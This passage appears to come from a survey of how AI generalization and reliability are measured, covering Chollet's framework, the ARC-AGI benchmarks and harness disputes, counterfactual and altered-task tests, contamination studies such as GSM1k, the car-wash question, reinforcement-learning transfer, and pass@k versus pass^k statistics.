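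Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) objects that the framework therefore offers no usable measure of generalization difficulty, and proposes a substitute called the g-index. A system reads an instruction in English and writes a program in the form of a flow diagram, which the researchers score by comparing its structure with that of a reference program. A new task's generalization difficulty is the distance, measured by the same comparison, between its reference program and the nearest programs in the training set. This distance is easy to compute for someone who has the whole training set and a reference program for every task, but outsiders have neither for a commercial language model.

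### From local to extreme generalization

Chollet offers a rough ranking of generalization for cases where the formula is impractical. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game shows no generalization, since it faces no uncertainty. Local generalization, or robustness, is handling new examples of a known task, such as sorting new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalization, or flexibility, is handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the creators did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only living things had reached this level, and that even the most advanced AI arguably fell short of broad generalization.

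A task may also be new to the system but not to its developer. Suppose a company guesses what kind of puzzle a test will contain, generates a million similar puzzles and trains a model on them. The test puzzles are still new to the model, so solving them shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization requires a kind of puzzle that neither the model nor the company has encountered, because it counts the company's guess as part of the system's preparation.

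The levels place robustness and transfer on a single scale of distance from past experience. An evaluator can therefore ask how far a borderline case, such as a translated question or a redesigned software tool, lies from the training data without first deciding whether it is a new task. The scale also makes it harder to present success on new cat photographs as evidence that a system can learn new tasks.

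Robustness in Chollet's sense means handling new examples, whereas a test of wording or surroundings keeps the same example and changes the conditions around it. A program could sort 95% of new photographs correctly and still change its answer when someone crops one. The single scale also leaves out consistency. It implies that a system high on the scale has mastered everything below, although a system might learn an unfamiliar game and then fail when the colours on the screen change.

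### The grid puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must discover that rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid shows green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, the cells inside the loops have turned yellow. The solver has to realise that only enclosed cells change colour, then produce the entire answer grid without a mistake.

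The puzzles rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things can be counted and that a line can enclose a space. They avoid language and cultural knowledge. People have core knowledge from early in life, so limiting the puzzles to it is meant to give human and machine solvers similar priors. The puzzles also limit solvers' experience, because each has its own rule and a solver sees only a few examples of it.

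ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's annual competition, gives the human results for both sets. Two people attempted the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had solved. So "humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each puzzle, not that an average person solves them all.

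ARC Prize divides its tasks into public ones for practice, a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a private set for the competition. Testing a model that runs on its provider's computers requires sending the semi-private tasks there. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain them, but acknowledges that limited leakage is possible over time.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player must explore, infer the goal, work out how the game responds to actions and plan a sequence of moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. After each action, an AI player receives the new screen as text. It is told which level it is on but not how the evaluators will score it.

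The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games before the release. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 40, an AI system that needs 200 actions has completed the level but learned it less efficiently. A score based only on completion would not show the difference.

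People who never completed a level don't affect its median, so the baseline describes successful players rather than typical ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official game records that the average human tester would score about 48%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its models compare well with people, but the estimate still indicates that 100% is far above an ordinary first attempt.

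### Scores up to November 2026

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for several years. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, solved about 5% of the puzzles. That December, a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that worked through problems at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% by July 2026.

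Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at the end of 2025 the best competition entry scored 24% and the best commercial model with no added software, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Opus 5 had passed 90% by July 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early test scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The table shows selected later entries from ARC Prize's *Results*, with their dates.

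| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
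| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The leading models thus score close to the maximum on all three benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the same score of 98.5%. This may mean that the remaining puzzles are faulty or ambiguous, though the scores alone can't confirm it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to interpret because the column doesn't list the harness used for each one, and the choice of harness can change the result enormously.

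### One model with two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two ARC-AGI-3 scores from ARC Prize in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran the model on the same semi-private games both times, but with harnesses that manage memory differently. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, a model keeps nothing between actions except the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

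The dispute that led to this arrangement began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI examined the runs and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

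ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported that the disagreement was partly about whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, the models were tested under different conditions even though the rules were the same. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish results from both harnesses.

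Its tests of Astra varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
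| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The effort setting has little effect on Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in that harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column and the odd dip at low effort in the Standard column are weak evidence of any real effect.

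The games are equally unfamiliar in both harnesses, and neither harness gives hints about them, but in the Standard harness a model must also write notes good enough to replace its own lost reasoning. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, without being worse at understanding new games. The Provider Adapter score is therefore better evidence of how well Astra learns when its memory works as it does in OpenAI's products. The Standard score is the better basis for comparing Astra with Sol. TNW notes that news coverage, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

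Some harnesses add much more than memory. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, a system that scored 38.1% on the public games in May 2026, when official scores for the best models were around 1% or less. It divided the work among six agents that built and revised a working simulation of each game. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such entries. They are also harder to interpret as evidence about a model, because people who had seen the public games may have designed the harness around those games. In Chollet's terms, the developers' knowledge would then be part of the system's priors.

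### Practice on similar puzzles

Secret test questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on puzzles of the same kind. Developers can learn the format and many of the ideas from the public tasks, then use a computer to generate as many variations as they need. Chollet himself raised this objection to earlier benchmarks that tested game-playing systems on new levels of a known game. He wrote that developers with the software that generates the levels can produce as much training data as they like.

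The models already have some familiarity with ARC. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on ARC puzzles, correctly matched the numbers in the grids to ARC's colours for them, although the test instructions mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model must have learned the convention from its training data, but this doesn't show that it had seen the test puzzles or how much the knowledge helped.

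In an experiment by Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without help. When given notes from a stronger model that had already played them, it scored 96.42 and produced a third as much output. Its parameters were presumably the same in both runs. Agno ran the test itself, and the notes covered the same games used in the test, which is a much greater advantage than practice on similar ones. Still, the result shows that familiarity with a game can turn a weak score into a nearly perfect one without any improvement in the model's ability to learn.

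ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, so that developers have less time to prepare for each. It tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that their models must serve too many purposes to specialise in puzzles. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Public tasks are more exposed, so a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

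New versions are the strongest of these defences. Comparing scores on the two sets can't detect practice on generated puzzles, because that would raise both scores together. The comparison also becomes less useful as models approach 100% on both sets, because the gap then shrinks whatever the cause. Nor does the gap always go in the expected direction. ARC Prize considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the semi-private ones, yet Sol scored higher on the public games in the official harness, at 13.3% compared with 7.8%.

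Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have risen so quickly because models became much better at learning new games, or because developers added similar games to their training once the benchmark made them important. OpenAI's July experiment shows that harness settings account for part of the low starting point, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations. Distinguishing between them would require a developer's training records, or a set of games unlike any that existed when the model was trained.

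### Computation in place of experience

A solver can check a proposed rule for a grid puzzle against the example pairs and try another if it fails. A system with enough computing power could therefore find the answer by testing a very large number of rules, even if it were poor at judging which were likely. Results from late 2025 show how much extra spending could raise scores. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 reached 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly revised its answers using Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle, as ARC Prize reported.

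ARC Prize responds by publishing costs alongside scores and, in principle, limiting them. Its testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs in the table above cost more than that. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and the cheapest Astra run cost more than 1,300 times that amount. Most of the payment to human players is for their time. Electricity equal to the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

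ARC-AGI-3 answers the objection differently, by counting actions. A player that tries everything uses many more actions than one that quickly understands the rules, even if each action takes little compute. Before the release, ARC Prize expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could complete the games. But in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize observed that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

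This is good evidence that Astra does not win by blind trial and error. But the action count covers only the experience a player gains inside the game. A model can use more computation to think at length before each action, and the count leaves that computation out. It also leaves out the vast amount of text and practice the model received in training, which would count towards $P$ or $E$ in Chollet's formula. Human players also bring decades of experience, which for many includes other video games. A lower action count therefore shows that Astra learns these games efficiently given what it already knows, which is narrower than the efficiency Chollet set out to measure.

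### Transfer beyond grids and games

Even a fair test of learning on puzzles might reveal little about learning elsewhere. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. All three benchmarks use small coloured grids and the same core knowledge. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploration and memory over many steps, and harness settings may explain part of the drop. But if success on the puzzles measured a general ability to learn new things, a model that did this well on them would probably do better on the games.

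Low scores can be just as misleading. OpenAI points out that Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 although it had completed *Pokémon FireRed*. In a different harness, it also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training data ended. Pokémon is heavily documented and *Slay the Spire 2* has a well-known predecessor, but anyone relying on the official score would still have underestimated how well the model could play new games in the products people use.

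ARC Prize accepts much of this objection. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with games that have fixed goals and always respond the same way to the same action. It does not claim that Astra's score amounts to AGI, but it regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalization. This is reasonable, since few people in 2019 would have expected a language model to learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most human players need. Chollet wrote that year that the deep learning models of the time resembled his lookup table, though he left open the possibility that later ones would generalize further.

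To test how far this ability extends, an evaluator could give models with different ARC-AGI-3 scores an unfamiliar task of another kind, such as learning an unknown programming language or operating a laboratory instrument with a new control system. The evaluator could then check whether the models with the highest scores also learn the new task fastest. Without such a result, a high score supports the claim that a model can learn small, rule-governed games from scratch, but it is weaker evidence for predictions about less orderly tasks.

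## Transfer measured by altering familiar tasks

A test of transfer can also start from a task that a system already does well. The evaluator changes the task so that it calls for a different method or answer, then compares the system's success on both versions. A system that has learned a general method should do about as well on each. If it relies on patterns repeated often in its training data, it should do worse on the altered version. The original task serves as a baseline, so the evaluator can tell a failure to transfer from a lack of the skill itself. But success can also fall for other reasons, such as the altered version being harder.

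### Changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess, to create what they call counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into an answer under background conditions $w$. An ordinary test uses new inputs but keeps $w$ the same, while a counterfactual task changes $w$.

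One example is addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and in which the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. In ordinary notation, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, adding 7 and 5 gives twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer becomes 63. Anyone who understands carrying just has to carry at nine instead of ten.

When told to reason step by step, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 39% in base 9. Its accuracy at working out the results of Python programs fell from 74% to 25% in an invented version of the language that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

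GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Its accuracy also fell much more with longer numbers outside base 10. On four-digit sums it scored 83% in base 10 and 15% in base 9. Both results suggest that its accuracy depended partly on how often a procedure appeared in its training data. But 39% is far too high to come from guessing, and models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that general reasoning and memorised procedures can coexist in the same model.

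### Changed numbers and extra clauses

Smaller alterations keep the rules and change the details of a question. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question, with new names and numbers but the same steps. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the range of scores on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

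The researchers were also struck by the variation between the 50 sets of questions. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, but chance alone can produce a gap that large. If a model had an independent 85% chance of solving each question, its best and worst results over 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 16 points.

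Other versions added clauses that changed the solution. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24. A 25% discount on bills above $10 then brings it down to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause. Extra steps give any solver more chances to make a mistake, so this fall alone isn't evidence of memorised patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on accuracy falling faster as the clauses accumulated, though they acknowledge that one clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

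The best-known alteration in GSM-Symbolic adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model tested did worse with such clauses, and the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, fell by more than 65%. This tests reliability more than transfer. Models may make this mistake because school problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so a model could learn to use every number it finds.

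### Freshly written equivalents

A third approach is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They used the new set, GSM1k, to test for contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

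A model with no drop may still have seen the public questions. Suppose it has memorised a share $m$ of them and solves any other question with probability $q$. Its score is $m + (1-m)q$ on the public test and $q$ on the new one, so

$$\text{gap} = m(1-q).$$

If a model has memorised 30% of the public questions, the gap is 12 points when $q$ is 0.6 and 1.5 points when $q$ is 0.95, because a strong model would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt the company kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone.

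The more contaminated models could still solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it got more than half of the GSM1k questions right, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size. In Chollet's ranking, solving these problems shows only local generalization, because they need the same methods as the old ones.

All these figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and school arithmetic is now too easy to separate the best systems. The Indian Express reported that AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. More recent tests alter everyday questions instead of school arithmetic.

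### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking makes sense for most errands over that distance, but this person has to drive because the car must be at the car wash.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through his company Opper's service. On a single attempt, 42 chose walking and 11 chose driving. When he asked each model ten times, five chose driving every time, 15 did so sometimes and 33 never did. Some correct answers came with reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, then used the same argument to recommend walking in all ten later attempts.

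*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) classified the wrong answers in a separate experiment. About 70% treated the question as only about distance. Roughly another 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

Some people complained that the prompt was unclear and left out necessary information, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, argued that an intentionally murky question will naturally confuse a model about what the user wants. Someone could read the question as asking whether 50 metres is worth driving at all, perhaps because the speaker's car is already at the car wash. The essay *The car wash problem* argues that the speaker's goal makes the meaning clear, since walking wouldn't get the car clean.

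The human results give the objection some support. Wunderlich had a survey company give 10,000 people the same two options, and only 71.5% chose driving, so a model that answers "walk" once has made the same choice as more than a quarter of them. Some of those people may have read the question differently, and others may have clicked without thinking.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

A model that answers the car-wash question correctly may recommend driving because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving in every question of this kind. To distinguish these, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, also ask a version in which the car isn't needed, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be there should now recommend walking.

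Their main benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 such pairs, most of which differ by only a word or two. In one pair, the altered version replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version and the best action differed between the two. This selection also answers the objection about ambiguity, at least for these scenarios.

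Let $p_A$ be the probability of choosing the action that meets the requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ the probability of choosing the same action when it doesn't. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always recommends driving has $p_A = p_R = 1$ and a selectivity of zero, although it would get full marks on the car-wash question. The researchers tested ten models seven times on each version.

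| | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when the requirement applied but fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' score is inflated because their own agreement determined which pairs were kept.

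Models still had particular trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They chose correctly an average of 73% of the time in these cases, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. When a person needed new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models recommended taking the car only 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven openly available models, and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. If the models based their answers on the need to have the car at the car wash, distance wouldn't matter there. But each model's preference for walking declined with distance in a similar way for both destinations, though it was weaker for the car wash. Qwen3.5-27B preferred walking up to 2 kilometres for coffee and up to 800 metres to wash the car. GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred driving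 to the car wash at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. The researchers measured these preferences from the probabilities of the words "walk" and "drive", without letting the models write anything first. Models that reason before answering may behave differently.

The paired scoring also made one remedy look less effective. Telling GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions raised its accuracy by 9 points on a broader benchmark of 500 prompts. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed the model's success when a requirement applied, and it raised the rate at which the model applied absent requirements by 5 points.

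*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The researchers deliberately kept questions that had made a strong model fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. Because every request is impossible, the test also doesn't measure how often a model would object to a reasonable plan.

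### Other explanations for a fall

An altered task may be harder than the original for any solver. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the usual one and then convert it. Comparing several alterations can help separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11, which familiarity readily explains but difficulty alone does not.

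The GSM1k researchers compared the difficulty of the two problem sets more directly. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

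People may also do worse on an altered task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues expect that people would slow down in an unfamiliar base but get the sums right with enough time, though they didn't test this. If people given the same time and instructions lost as much accuracy as the model, the model's drop would still show that its skill didn't transfer fully, but not that it is more rigid than a person.

Alternatively, the model may have misunderstood the new rule. The 2023 study checked this by testing whether models could give the number that follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains little of its drop to 39% on the sums. Claude was right only 47.5% of the time, which makes its failures at base-9 addition harder to interpret. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88% in base 9. A gap of 12 points remained, but such quick improvement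 is evidence that the model could adapt its method when shown how.

Contamination produces the same pattern by raising the score on the original version. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops on GSM1k's new questions ($r^2 = 0.36$), as one would expect if they had memorised some of the GSM8K questions. An evaluator can help separate the two causes by testing new questions under both the old and new rules. If a model's score falls on new questions under the old rules, memorisation is the likely cause. If it falls only when the rules change, the model probably depends on the customary method.

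A fall in performance also doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues took misleadingly framed requests that models had gone along with and removed the framing. The models could then often state the fact they had failed to act on. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its only instructions were a short reasoning guide. When the same guide was placed inside longer instructions written for a commercial product, the model answered correctly in 0–30% of trials.

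Conversely, a model that does equally well on the original and altered versions of a task may have trained on the altered one, as can happen with the ARC puzzles. Danilevsky said that people can no longer reproduce the car-wash failure at home because models have learned the question from online discussions.

### Training in one subject and testing in another

Evaluators who alter a task usually have to guess how familiar a model was with each version. Training experiments give researchers more control because they choose what training to add. Many recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives a reward for correct answers and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. The researchers then test the model on subjects that the extra training did not cover.

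Gains from training carry over most easily between similar tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on some types of problem and tested them on other types in the same category, where accuracy rose by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved performance in knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on those subjects did improve mathematics and programming, so transfer can run in only one direction.

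Some subjects improve even when a model trains on others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning in any of four subjects made a small model better at mathematics, but its performance on logic problems and puzzles hardly changed unless it trained on them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar division. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other subjects, but logic, simulation and work with tables mostly needed training of their own. The study's explanation is that models already know a great deal about the first three from their original training, and reinforcement learning brings this knowledge out. It cites earlier work in which even rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right improved mathematical results. If this explanation is correct, much of the apparent transfer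 to mathematics comes from drawing out an existing skill.

Part of a gain can also come from learning how to present an answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of general mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated worked examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But the original score was low largely because the model hadn't formatted its answers as the marking software expected, which the imitation stage taught it to do. The final 10-point gain is therefore better evidence of transfer than the initial 42-point gain.

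*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning on mathematics made two small models worse at other subjects. They did as well as before or slightly better on general reasoning and programming.

Researchers still disagree about how far such gains reach. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled. Its experiments train the same models on mathematics either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions, which helps separate the effect of the subject from that of the training method. They also train one of the models on 48,000 mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems, to test whether a little variety changes what transfers.

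## Reliability over repeated attempts and long tasks

An agent that scores 60% on a benchmark may fail the same tasks on every run or different ones each time. Evaluators can find out which by running each task several times. If the agent always fails the same tasks, users can learn to do those themselves, but if the failures vary, they have to check everything. Reliability also matters for long tasks, because an agent may have to get dozens of steps right in a row to finish one.

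### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, is $p^k$ when the attempts are independent and each has success probability $p$. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. Under the same assumptions,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For a task with $p = 0.9$, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can run eight candidate programs through a set of checks and keep one that works. An airline whose agent handles the same kind of rebooking eight times a day needs all eight to be right, so pass^k is the better guide.

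Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators run $n$ attempts and count the successes, $c$. The obvious estimate of pass^k, $(c/n)^k$, is too high on average, because lucky runs raise the power by more than unlucky runs lower it. For $k = 2$ the expected excess is $p(1-p)/n$. The same shortcut makes pass@k too low. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues at OpenAI corrected the estimate of pass@k by counting the ways to pick $k$ attempts out of the $n$. The same method works for pass^k:

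$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on eight of ten attempts. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%. Cubing 0.8 would have given 51.2%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of three contains at least one success. That is too high for this one task, but the errors average out over many tasks.

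Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) brought pass^k into agent testing with *τ-bench*, in which an agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent must follow a written policy and has tools for reading and changing a database, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so pass^k here measures a little robustness as well as consistency.

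GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but a little under 25% on all eight attempts (pass^8). The drop attracted attention because an agent that helps one customer and fails the next is hard to deploy. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. Its score was far higher because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

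### How pass^k depends on the spread of failures

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and an agent averages 50%. If it succeeds half the time on each task, its average pass^2 is 25%. If it succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other, its average pass^2 is 41%. If it always succeeds on one and always fails on the other, its average pass^2 is 50%.

This holds for any number of tasks. Let task $i$ have success probability $p_i$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average over $N$ tasks. The function $x^k$ curves upwards for $k \geq 2$, so by a standard result called Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. No $p_i^k$ is larger than $p_i$ itself, which gives an upper limit too:

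$$\bar{p}^{\,k} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k \;\leq\; \bar{p}$$

For a fixed average success rate $\bar{p}$, pass^k is lowest and pass@k is highest, at $1 - (1-\bar{p})^k$, when every task has the same success probability. When the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails the rest, pass^k is highest and pass@k falls to $\bar{p}$.

Where a measured pass^k falls between these limits shows how far failures concentrate on particular tasks. The raw pass^k doesn't show this on its own because it also rises with the average success rate. For example, an agent can gain ten points of pass^k by learning new tasks while remaining just as inconsistent on the tasks it already solved some of the time.

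### Repeated failures in ShellBench

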